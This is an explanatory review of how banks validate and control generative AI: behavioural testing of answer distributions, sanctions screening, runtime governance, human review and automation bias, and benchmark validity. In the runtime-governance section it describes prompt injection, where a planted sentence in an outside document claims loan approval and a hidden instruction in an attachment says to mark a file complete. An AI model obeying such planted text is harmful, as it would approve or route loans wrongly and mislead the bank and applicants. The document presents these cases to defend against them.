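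Finally, the testers break the results down by topic, type of question and combinations of the two. The manual system might do well on questions about trusts and on multi-step questions, yet fail on multi-step questions about trusts. This breakdown is probably the most useful part of the method for a bank, because it shows where to add a control.

Sudjianto and colleagues acknowledge that poorly defined topics leave gaps in the tests and that a small or uniform group of human labellers weakens the calibration. Their paper explains and illustrates a method but doesn't report a test of whether it finds the faults that later appear in use.

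### Estimating the distribution of answers

Two years later, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) gave the approach a more explicit statistical form in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. They work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa but write in a personal capacity, and they thank Sudjianto for comments on the manuscript. Some of the related work they cite is still unpublished, including a 2026 draft by Sudjianto on using AI to search for failures.

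The tester chooses one task, fixes the whole test setup, and runs the task $N$ times, each in a new session so that no run can draw on an earlier one. The tester then assigns each response to a category, because "Complete." and "This file is complete" are the same answer in different words. In one test on music, 50 responses with 50 different wordings named only five albums.

If category $i$ occurs $n_i$ times, its estimated probability is $\hat{p}_i = n_i/N$. The full list of these probabilities is the estimated distribution. The tester then changes the prompt, runs the task another $N$ times and estimates a second distribution, $\hat{q}$. The change might be a slight rewording, something a user could plausibly add, a demographic detail or a stress scenario. The total variation distance measures how far the answers have moved:

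$$D_{\text{TV}}(\hat{p},\hat{q}) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\left|\hat{p}_i-\hat{q}_i\right|$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. In between, it is the share of probability that has moved from some answers to others. It doesn't show whether the change was for the better, so the tester also lists the undesirable outcomes, $\mathcal{U}$, and adds up their probabilities:

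$$P_{\mathcal{U}}(\hat{p}) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{U}}\hat{p}_i$$

To assess a safeguard, the tester compares this probability without the safeguard, $P_{\mathcal{U}}^{(0)}$, and with it, $P_{\mathcal{U}}^{(c)}$. The relative reduction is

$$E = 1-\frac{P_{\mathcal{U}}^{(c)}}{P_{\mathcal{U}}^{(0)}}$$

Suppose the loan-sorting bank applies this to one file that lacks a tax return. The model should answer "incomplete", so "complete" is the undesirable answer. The bank runs the file 100 times with its usual prompt, 100 times with a reworded prompt, and 100 times with a safeguard that makes the model list every required document before it answers.

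| | Complete | Incomplete | Unclear | Distance from usual prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 70 | 25 | 5 | – | – |
| Reworded prompt | 40 | 55 | 5 | 0.30 | 43% |
| Safeguard | 7 | 80 | 13 | 0.63 | 90% |

The safeguard removes nine-tenths of the errors on this file, but it produces more "unclear" answers, each of which takes a clerk some time to handle. If the bank can put a cost $C_i$ on each answer, it can calculate the expected loss, $\sum_i \hat{p}_i C_i$. At $40 for a missed document and $5 for an unclear answer, the loss falls from $28.25 to $3.45 a run. The bank would also have to test the safeguard on complete files, since a model that called every file incomplete would score a relative reduction of 100%.

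### The borrower experiment

Garcia-Lorite and Merino tried the method on a small credit task. A borrower has an income of €60,000, annual debt payments of €24,000 and no missed payments, so the debt-to-income ratio is 40%. Under the rules in the prompt, a borrower with no missed payments is Low risk if the ratio is below 30%, Medium if it is 30% to 50% and High if it is above 50%, so the right answer is Medium.

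They put this to Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite with five different endings to the prompt:

1. Calculate the ratio, then answer only with the class.
2. Give the class, then explain it on the next line.
3. Review the ratio, then answer only with the class.
4. Classify, calculate the ratio and classify again, then answer only with the class.
5. Give the ratio on one line and the class on the next.

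Each prompt ran 100 times at each of three temperatures, 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0, for 1,500 responses in all. The answers depended strongly on the wording, although the borrower and the rules never changed. The observed error was calling the borrower High risk. Telling the model to review the ratio did not reliably help, and such changes sometimes made the results worse.

In some responses to Prompt 2, the model first answered "High risk", then worked out that 40% falls in the Medium band and corrected the class to Medium. A tester who scores only the first class given would mark these responses wrong, while one who scores the full answer would mark 100% of runs right. The model may make this mistake because it has to give the class before writing out any calculation.

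The score a bank should use depends on how it uses the model's answer. If software routes loan applications by the first line of the answer, the correction comes too late and the errors are real. A loan officer who reads to the end would get the right class and some reason to distrust it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino conclude that the mapping from responses to categories is part of the measurement and needs validating too.

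The experiment strongly supports the claim that behavioural testing can find failures. The testers found one on simple arithmetic that a single trial run could easily have missed, and they needed no access to the model's internals. Behavioural testing is also meant to tell a bank how the model will do on its real work, but 1,500 runs on a single borrower help very little with that. They don't show what happens at a ratio of 31%, or after one missed payment. For some borrowers, the rules don't determine a right answer. One missed payment is enough for Medium and a ratio above 50% is enough for High, so a borrower with a ratio of 55% and one missed payment fits both.

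### Measuring a safeguard

The second experiment used a question that has no right answer but was convenient for testing a safeguard. The authors asked the same model to name the single best album ever. It nearly always chose Pink Floyd's *The Dark Side of the Moon*, and otherwise the Beatles' *Abbey Road*. They then treated the Pink Floyd album as the undesirable outcome and tried to suppress it by placing a statement before the question. The percentages show how often the album still came up in 50 runs, with the relative reduction in brackets.

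| Statement before the question | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| The album is overrated | 74% (18%) | 58% (34%) | 50% (39%) |
| The user doesn't like the album | 0% (100%) | 4% (95%) | 4% (95%) |

Both statements express a low opinion of the album, but one was a much better safeguard than the other. The position of the statement also mattered. In the runs above, it came in a separate prompt before the question. When the statement of dislike and the question were in the same prompt, the album did not appear in any of 300 runs at temperature 2.0. If a bank tests a safeguard in one position and deploys it in another, the test therefore does not show how well the deployed safeguard works.

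The same method can check for unequal treatment. At temperature 2.0, the model named the Pink Floyd album in 98% of runs when the user said she was female, 84% when the user said he was male, and 82% when the user said neither. As the user's stated age rose from 60 to 70, *Abbey Road* replaced it as the most common choice. These differences hardly matter for music, but the bank would have a serious problem if changing only an applicant's age or sex changed the loan sorter's answers.

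Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Garcia-Lorite and Merino count a probability as changed when it moves by more than 6 percentage points, or three runs out of 50. But if a model names an album in 82% of runs, two sets of 50 runs will differ by more than that over a third of the time, even when nothing has changed. The 16-point rise for female users is harder to explain by chance. A bank could settle such questions with more runs, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino show how to judge how many are needed by resampling a set of 300 responses.

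### The sanctions-screening case

Maheshwari's *Generative artificial intelligence in model risk management*, published in the *Journal of Risk Model Validation*, presents a case study closer to real banking. It covers the validation of a language model that reduces the number of alerts in sanctions screening, where banks compare the names of customers and payees with lists of people and companies under sanctions. The screening software flags every near match, so analysts have to clear many false alarms. Maheshwari leads model risk control for legal and compliance at a large US bank.

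The study extends the principles of SR 11-7 with three behavioural measures, which broadly cover how much the answers vary with the wording of the prompt, how stable they are, and how well they agree with human judgement. Maheshwari reports that, under the bank's existing governance, the model improved precision and made decisions easier to audit.

Sanctions screening suits this kind of testing because the task is narrow and analysts' past decisions provide an answer key. But precision, the share of alerts that are true matches, can be a misleading measure of success. If 10,000 alerts include 20 true matches, and a model dismisses 8,000 alerts, including two of the true matches, precision rises from 0.2% to 0.9% (18 of 2,000). Analysts then have a fifth as many alerts to review, but the bank misses a tenth of the sanctioned parties it could have caught.

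A validator therefore also needs the rate of missed matches. A random sample of 1,000 alerts would contain only about two true matches, far too few to estimate that rate. The validator could add known matches to the test, but the test would then be less like the bank's ordinary flow of alerts.

### What supporters concede

Garcia-Lorite and Merino write that exhaustive validation is "infeasible" because a task can be phrased in so many ways, and that some failures will come from interactions nobody considered before deployment. They see testing before launch as a way to reduce uncertainty about foreseeable behaviour. A sample may still miss rare answers. When the researchers increased the number of runs from 50 to 300 for the statement of dislike, the number of different albums rose from seven to 11.

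Supporters of behavioural testing also concede that it has practical limits. When a vendor's model is closed, the tester can't confirm that repeated runs are independent of each other. The results hold only for the model, prompt and configuration tested, and the testing is expensive. If a bank that uses a model to sort loan files ran each of 1,000 files 100 times under five prompts, it would need 500,000 runs. Most banks would run each file only a few times and do the long series only for files on which the answers disagree.

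Sharma supports validation but accepts that it cannot be as exhaustive for generative AI as for models that always give the same output for the same input. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Sharma calls human review "the single most important control" against risks such as hallucination, and also recommends moving from back-testing outputs towards continuous supervision. In this version of the view, validation has the narrower purpose of finding weaknesses that reviewers and other controls must then deal with.

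A bank can rely on a validated prompt from the library of approved prompts only if its staff use it word for word. In the borrower experiment, rewording the final instruction was enough to change the answers.

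## The view that uses should be controlled because the model cannot be validated

In 2026, the head of AI at a large global bank told the trade publication Risk.net, "You cannot validate a foundation model." This person, whom *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* does not name, also thought banks should not validate Microsoft's Copilot.

Validators judge a model against its intended use, but a foundation model has no single intended use. One employee asks Copilot to shorten an email, and another asks it to compare the terms of two loans. No single error rate describes both tasks, and nobody can list the tasks employees will think of next year.

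The vendor can change the model at any time, and users can type anything into it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* concludes that traditional validation of such tools before deployment is "nearly impossible".

If the model cannot be validated, a validation report could do harm. A loan officer who hears that Copilot passed validation may check its summaries of loan files less carefully, even if the validators never tested it on files of that kind. Supporters of this view would rather the bank assume that the model will sometimes fail in ways nobody predicted, and limit the damage.

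### Assistants as productivity tools

Most banks avoided having to validate Copilot and similar assistants by classifying them as productivity tools. An assistant that drafts emails does not obviously produce the quantitative estimates that defined a model under SR 11-7. If the banks had called these assistants models, their validators would have had to justify the design of systems they could not inspect and back-test answers that vary from one run to the next.

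Banks also wanted to move fast. According to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, most people in the industry saw validation as a roadblock and thought they had to keep up with AI. JPMorganChase has given generative AI tools to more than 200,000 employees, according to an American Banker article on AI outages. Since April 2026, American banks have not needed the label to keep assistants out of the model risk guidance, because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI.

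The label fits some uses badly. WatersTechnology's *Model risk in the age of generative AI* lists assessing credit risk, alongside writing emails, among the tasks for which banks deploy generative AI. An estimate of credit risk is exactly the kind of output the 2011 definition was meant to cover, whatever software produces it.

### Controls in place of validation

A bank that takes this view relies on controls around the model. At the loan-sorting bank, they might look like this:

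| Control | At the bank | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Staff may ask which documents a file contains, but not whether to lend | Staff stretch the rule |
| Approved prompts | Staff use wording that the bank has tried out | Someone rewords it |
| Human review | An officer reads the file before acting on the answer | The officer trusts the answer and skims |
| Limits on access | The software can read files but cannot send email or change records | Someone widens the access for convenience |
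| Live checks | A program blocks any answer that does not list every required document | The list itself is wrong |
| Fallback | Clerks take over when the model fails | There are too few clerks left |

Limits on access are the most dependable of these controls, because they work whatever the model does. Software with no connection to the email system cannot email an applicant. An instruction in the prompt not to send email is much weaker, since the model may not follow it.

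Fallback procedures seem to be a weak point. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software, surveyed 230 US bank professionals about AI incidents. When asked what their bank was least prepared for, about 34% chose the lack of a "kill switch" (a procedure for shutting a model down) and 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators. The headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) adds the two figures together and overstates them, because a bank may still have a procedure for the thing it is least prepared for.

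### The runtime-governance proposal

Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services*, give the most detailed plan for controlling use. They argue that a bank cannot test every path a multi-step agentic system might take, so software should enforce the bank's rules at each step while the system runs. They call this runtime governance.

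The plan has seven steps, here applied to the loan sorter:

1. Independent risk staff draw up a catalogue of capabilities. Each capability is an AI component that performs a limited set of actions, with stated permissions and constraints. The loan sorter might have one for identifying documents, one for comparing them with the bank's checklist and one for routing the file.
2. The business unit tests each capability against the ways it could fail, such as mistaking a payslip for a tax return. Risk staff challenge the tests and approve the thresholds.
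3. The business unit describes the new use as a combination of capabilities, and the bank assigns it to one of four risk tiers. The tier depends mainly on what the system may do and how much harm a failure would cause.
4. Programmers write the permitted order of steps into software. They then try to make the system break that order, using both ordinary and hostile files.
5. In live use, the software checks every step and blocks any that the rules do not allow.
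6. Staff watch for changes in the overall pattern, such as a rise in the share of files that the system passes to a clerk.
7. A new model version, prompt or permission sets off fresh tests and a new approval, as does an incident.

Ordinary code makes the decisions in step 5, without asking the language model. At step $t$, it looks at the state of the case, $s_t$, and at thresholds that the bank has set, $\Theta$, and returns 1 for "allow" or 0 for "block". For routing a file as complete, the bank's rule might be

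$$f(s_t,\Theta)=1 \quad\text{only if}\quad \text{Verified}(s_t)=1,\ \ \text{Confidence}(s_t)\ge\theta,\ \ \text{Length}(s_t)<L_{\max}$$

In words, the conditions are that a separate check has confirmed the list of documents, the evidence for it is strong enough, and the system has not used up its allowed number of steps. The file goes to a clerk as an escalation if the system has an answer but cannot confirm it, and as an abstention if the system runs out of steps without an answer. Szpruch and colleagues would have the bank count these separately, because more escalations suggest that verification is getting worse, while more abstentions suggest harder files or too few allowed steps.

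They illustrate the plan with a system that drafts credit memos. A document from an outside party contains a planted sentence saying that the credit committee has approved the loan. A system restrained only by a prompt might treat this as a real approval and release the memo. Under runtime governance, the software releases nothing until it finds an authenticated approval record, which a sentence in a document cannot create.

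The loan sorter would get less protection. If an applicant hides the instruction "mark this file complete" in an attachment, the code will still demand a tax return. But the language model decides which pages are tax returns, and hidden text might mislead it about that. The same weakness appears elsewhere in the credit example, where the model double-counts a company's earnings and a ratio comes out as 2.82 instead of 1.82. A calculator will catch this error if it recomputes the ratio from the original accounts, but will return 2.82 again if it starts from the model's double-counted figures.

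The credit memo example is invented, and Szpruch and colleagues report no trial of the whole plan in a bank. Still, the idea has support among practitioners. Risk executives from US Bank, Truist and HSBC, among others, reviewed drafts. The plan also draws on *MI9* by Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in model risk management at Barclays. Singapore's financial regulator has published an industry white paper along similar lines, according to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*.

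### Foundation models and applications

The AI head's reason concerns foundation models, but Copilot is an application built on one. Even if nobody can validate the foundation model, someone might still be able to validate what a bank builds with it.

The objection about purpose does not apply to the loan sorter, which has only one task. The objection about vendors still applies, but it limits only how long a result stays valid. The bank cannot test every input because the possibilities are endless, but regulators have never required exhaustive testing, and the bank can still estimate an error rate from a sample.

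Copilot is harder to validate, but at least one bank has tried. Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking*, describe how Virgin Money and the accounting firm PwC validated such tools under British rules. They tested three uses: drafting, summarising and answering questions about documents. Other language models generated test data and graded the answers, and subject experts also reviewed results. The two firms evaluated more than a thousand outputs for qualities such as accuracy, privacy and tone. If those outputs were spread evenly over the three uses, a 90% accuracy rate for any one of them would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

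This work answers the claim that nobody can validate an assistant for anything. It doesn't cover employees who ask Copilot to do something untested, so a bank would still need rules that keep staff within the tested uses. The runtime plan also relies on validation, since its second step amounts to validating each capability. The AI head's view is convincing only as the narrower claim that a bank cannot validate a foundation model once for every use.

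### Testing the safeguards

A control is only as useful as its success rate, which someone has to measure. Szpruch and colleagues write that many banks assume their guardrails work and don't test them as they would test a model, and that safeguards written into a prompt give "an illusion of control".

They also distrust using language models to check other language models, because such a checker tends to check whether an answer looks reasonable, so a fluent answer with a wrong number can pass. Sudjianto's 2024 method used embedding similarity as one of its scores, but the 2026 paper calls similarity unsuitable as the main control where mistakes are serious, because it handles negation and numerical limits poorly.

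Adding controls helps less than expected when they share a weakness. Suppose an automatic check misses 20% of the loan sorter's errors and a loan officer misses 30%. If the misses are independent, 6% of errors get past both. If blurred photographs cause both to miss the same errors, the share could be as high as 20%. The bank can measure this overlap only by running both controls on the same difficult files.

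### Human review at volume

Whether people can review everything depends on how much the system handles. The loan sorter handles 20,000 files a year, or 80 per working day. One clerk spending six minutes on each could check them all, although the bank would then save little labour. Bank of America's virtual assistant Erica handles more than 58 million interactions a month, according to American Banker. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 6,000 full-time staff.

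If people review only some cases, the bank has to know how many they need to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. At the loan-sorting bank, that difference would mean reviewing about 1,900 more files a year, which the bank could not predict from the vendor's accuracy score.

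Review also fails when the reviewer has time but trusts the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

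No real AI system produced those suggestions, and users in a clinic might soon stop trusting a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. But rarer errors could well be harder to catch. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University, told American Banker (*Another potential AI problem*, 2026) that people who find nothing wrong day after day will "tune out".

Newer experiments with AI agents had similar results. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed faulty work when a test visibly failed. When nothing signalled the defect, they often missed it and remained highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

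Better displays may not help people oversee agents more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, provides some evidence on the other side. It compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. The comparison does not show how doctors responded when the chatbot was wrong, which a bank would need to know about its own reviewers.

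How hard an answer is to check also matters. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to verify. A loan officer can open a file and quickly see whether it contains a tax return, but an officer who sees only the model's summary has almost nothing to check it against.

The bank can measure its reviewers much as it measures the model. Leigh Coney, a consultant whom American Banker cites, recommends planting errors in AI output and recording how many the reviewers catch. If the bank planted 100 files with a missing document and officers caught 70, their estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take 9 percentage points. At that rate, if the model wrongly passed 500 incomplete files a year, the officers would miss between 105 and 195 of them. The true number could be higher, because planted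 errors make mistakes more common than usual and may keep reviewers alert.

Such results count against using human review as a bank's only safeguard for an untested model. They also bear on a disagreement about high-stakes uses. The OCC suggests that such uses may warrant more direct human oversight, while Szpruch and colleagues say they should no longer rely mainly on a person checking at the moment of action. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the credit-memo system still needs human approval before release. Software ensures that someone has approved the memo, but not that they have read it.

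### Relabelling and delay

Critics of the productivity-tool label reply that it doesn't change the risk. If an assistant's summary omits a borrower's second mortgage, the bank may make a bad loan even if its inventory lists the assistant as a productivity tool. The OCC suggests classifying risk by the possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the AI and how closely people oversee it, none of which depends on the label. American Banker notes that auditors already trace the output of generative AI through credit models and into the reserves that banks hold against bad loans.

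The label changed who reviewed the tool. Once an assistant is outside model risk management, no validator has to check how often its summaries are wrong, and the lawyers and security staff who still review it are unlikely to do so.

Supporters of fast adoption answer that waiting has risks too. PYMNTS reported that the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, urged regulators to consider "the risks of not innovating". American Banker gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds software vulnerabilities. Criminals with similar tools will not wait for a bank to finish its validation, so a bank that delays its own defences may be less safe.

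That argument is good when applied to security tools, because an attacker gains from each week of delay. It is much weaker for the loan sorter, because a three-month trial alongside the clerks would mainly cost the bank three months of savings.

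## The view that many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to

Critics who doubt that a "reasoning" benchmark measures reasoning accept that measurement is possible, but they complain that benchmark developers rarely show that they have measured the property in the benchmark's name.

### Properties that nobody can observe directly

Testers cannot measure reasoning directly, as they can height. They have to infer it from something observable, such as answers to puzzles. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality, and call such a property a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures.

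A benchmark score is evidence about a construct only if the items represent the construct and the score varies with it. An arithmetic test with no subtraction fails the first condition because it leaves out part of arithmetic. On a reasoning benchmark, the second condition means that a model that reasons better should score higher, and that a model should not gain or lose many points for an unrelated reason, such as how well it follows formatting instructions.

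Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is "a social science measurement challenge". Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring abstract and disputed concepts such as ideology and democracy. "Reasoning", "safety" and "bias" are similarly abstract and disputed, so Wallach and colleagues propose that AI researchers borrow social scientists' procedure. Researchers would start with everything people mean by a concept, narrow that to an explicit definition, turn the definition into an instrument such as a set of items with a scoring rule, and only then measure.

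AI researchers often don't define precisely what a benchmark is meant to measure. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, define a stereotype only loosely. The online workers who helped make them had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, and could disagree about, for instance, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

An explicit definition also lets more people help check the test. At the loan-sorting bank, a loan officer who knows nothing about software can say whether a file with an unsigned tax return is complete. A programmer can then check whether the test applies that rule.

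### The chain in one benchmark

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias in answering questions. According to its makers' paper, *BBQ* (2021), it contains 58,492 examples, which they generated from templates written by hand, each based on a documented bias. The steps from concept to conclusion look like this:

| Step | In BBQ | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Social bias | People disagree about what counts |
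| Definition | Relying on a stereotype to answer a question | Other forms of bias, such as insults, fall outside it |
| Items | Short passages, each with a question and three possible answers | The stereotypes that matter in a given use may be missing |
| Score | Share of correct answers | A model can lose points for reasons other than bias |
| Interpretation | "The model is unbiased" | Answering a quiz is different from handling loan applications |

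Interpreting the score is the weakest step. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, give this example item: "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may have relied on a stereotype, or it may have reasoned badly.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly on BBQ, a bias benchmark. One picks the stereotyped answer in all 100 of its mistakes, and the other in only 50. Both are 90% accurate, but only the first leans towards the stereotype. BBQ also has bias scores, which would differ between the two models. These scores run from −100 to +100, and values near zero indicate little or no lean (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025). Developers publish accuracy more often than the bias scores. Desai and colleagues list 11 major model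 releases between April 2025 and March 2026. Developers published BBQ accuracy for three of them, and for two of those three it was the only bias benchmark result.

### Comparing benchmarks with one another

If two benchmarks measure the same construct, models should rank in roughly the same order on both, which researchers call convergent validity. If they measure different constructs, the rankings should agree less, which is discriminant validity.

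Desai and colleagues, who include several of the authors of *Position*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings were uninformative or unreliable. For each remaining pair they calculated a rank correlation, $\rho$, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To test whether BBQ accuracy belongs with reasoning or with bias, they took

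$$R = \text{average } |\rho| \text{ with reasoning benchmarks} - \text{average } |\rho| \text{ with other bias benchmarks}$$

and got 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. A model's rank on BBQ accuracy was thus more closely tied to its rank on reasoning tests than to its rank on other tests of bias.

This result is less decisive than it looks. The bias benchmarks agreed poorly with one another, so almost any one of them would correlate weakly with the rest. Desai and colleagues also did not control for general ability, which may raise a model's scores on many tests. The gym example is stronger evidence, because it shows how a model that reasons badly would lose points. The correlation suggests that such losses are common enough to affect the rankings.

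In the wider results, rankings on tests of different abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed as closely as rankings on two tests of the same ability. A vendor that publishes separate scores for "knowledge" and "reasoning" may therefore be publishing much the same information twice. When Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks graded by a language model from the rest, a shared way of grading strongly predicted that two benchmarks would agree (a coefficient of 0.53), while a shared concept did not (−0.06). When they divided the benchmarks into three formats instead, a shared concept did predict agreement, but about half as strongly as a shared format.

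Some benchmarks did well. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and tests of whether it refuses harmless ones tended to rank models in opposite orders (average correlation −0.42), as one would expect if cautious models do well on the first and badly on the second. OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, was clearly closer to its own group than to any group of ability tests. Weak agreement among safety tests may also not mean that the tests are faulty, since "safety" covers many things that need not go together.

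### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how researchers make benchmarks. It began with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

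One reviewer coded each article against a fixed list of questions about the concept, the task, the scoring and the conclusions. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

The main counts were:

- 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but just under half of those definitions were contested.
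- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% drew some or all of their items from whatever data was easily available.
- 38% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53% offered some evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Easily available test items can mislead, as an example from the review shows. Examiners who set a mathematics exam for students without calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

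Bean and colleagues found at least one weakness in nearly every article, which is unsurprising because they looked at many aspects of each one. They also judged what researchers wrote, which is only indirect evidence about the benchmarks. A benchmark can be valid even if its makers never argued that it was, and the 53% who offered evidence of validity may not have offered good evidence. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, as well as everything since 2024.

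### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, ask how likely a benchmark is to mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. Their tool, BenchRisk, uses a method from reliability engineering, in which engineers try to anticipate how a machine and the people who run it could fail. They read the public documents of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes (ways a benchmark could give its users faulty information) and 196 mitigations.

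Each failure mode belongs to one of five dimensions:

- Comprehensiveness: do the items cover what the score is meant to be about?
- Intelligibility: will users understand the result?
- Consistency: is the score stable enough to rely on?
- Correctness: does anything push the score systematically up or down?
- Longevity: will the benchmark still be reliable after developers have had time to train for it?

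Experts give each failure mode a severity, $s$, between 0 and 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. Each mitigation that the benchmark's makers have adopted cuts the severity by some share $a_m$, the likelihood by some share $b_m$, or both. The benchmark earns points for the risk removed:

$$\text{points} = s - s\prod_m (1-a_m)(1-b_m)$$

For instance, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their model until it does well. This has a severity of 0.8. The makers of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, restrict such runs, which cuts the likelihood by 0.7. AILuminate therefore earns 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, earns nothing here because anyone can download it. Adding up the points in each dimension and rescaling them gives a score from 0, for no risk removed, to 100, for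 all known risk removed. A selection of the results:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (safety) | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private set (puzzles) | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| BBQ (bias) | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
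| MMLU (exam questions) | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5 | 41 | 17 | 60 | 34 | 31 |

Every benchmark except AILuminate and the private ARC-AGI set scored below 30 for longevity. Most come from academics, who publish their data so that others can repeat the work. This openness helps research, as McGregor and colleagues accept, but it is bad for a buyer because a developer can train a model on published items. None of the 26 benchmarks scored above 59 for comprehensiveness, and the makers of 16 had done nothing about the risk of defining the task too broadly for the benchmark to cover.

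The scores are expert judgements, and other experts might well give different ones. Five of BenchRisk's authors separately assessed BBQ, and all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. AILuminate's first place also calls for caution, because BenchRisk grew out of a list of problems that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor had noticed in their own work, and some of AILuminate's makers helped write BenchRisk. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that starting with these benchmarks may have favoured them in some ways and penalised them in others.

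BenchRisk also counts precautions without checking whether they worked. BBQ has one of the higher correctness scores, 66, yet its accuracy figure may partly measure reasoning. McGregor and colleagues looked for evidence that benchmarks with high longevity scores stay difficult for longer, but they had only seven suitable benchmarks, too few for a conclusion. A bank could use BenchRisk as a list of questions for a vendor, but it would have less justification for choosing one benchmark over another because of a difference of a few points.

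### Errors in the audits themselves

Someone who checks a benchmark can make mistakes too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, studied a common kind of check, in which the auditor edits the items and sees whether the scores change only when they should. Rewording a question should change little. Reversing its meaning should often change a lot. They compared the two with a ratio:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{average change after edits to the property being tested}}{\text{largest average change after edits to format or wording}}$$

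A ratio well above 1 suggests that the model responds more to the substance than to the surface. Li and colleagues ran this audit on five safety benchmarks with two small open models, and recorded every fault they found in their own software. The faults fell into five groups:

1. Some edits never reached the model. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, a change to the answer labels altered none of the prompts that the scoring program used, so the model looked perfectly stable.
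2. The software could not read the answers. On TruthfulQA, it understood only 44% of one model's replies and counted the rest as wrong.
3. The scoring was wrong. One model got 99% on CrowS-Pairs, apparently for fairness, because the program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct one.
4. The error bars were wrong, because the program drew the original and edited items separately instead of in pairs.
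5. The ratio did not suit the benchmark. In BBQ, swapping one social group for another should leave a fair model's behaviour unchanged, so a low ratio may mean either a bad benchmark or a fair model.

In the BBQ case, one model's answers didn't change at all after such swaps. But it got only 34% of the original questions right, about the rate expected from guessing among three options, so it may have been ignoring the passages.

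All of these faults produced believable numbers. Li and colleagues introduced one of them while repairing another, and noticed it only because they inspected the raw outputs. They propose six checks that an audit should pass, such as proof that the edits reached the scoring program, and ask auditors to publish a record of every fault found and how it changed the results. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark could have passed all six checks, because two were still only proposals, so their failure to pass is not evidence about the benchmarks.

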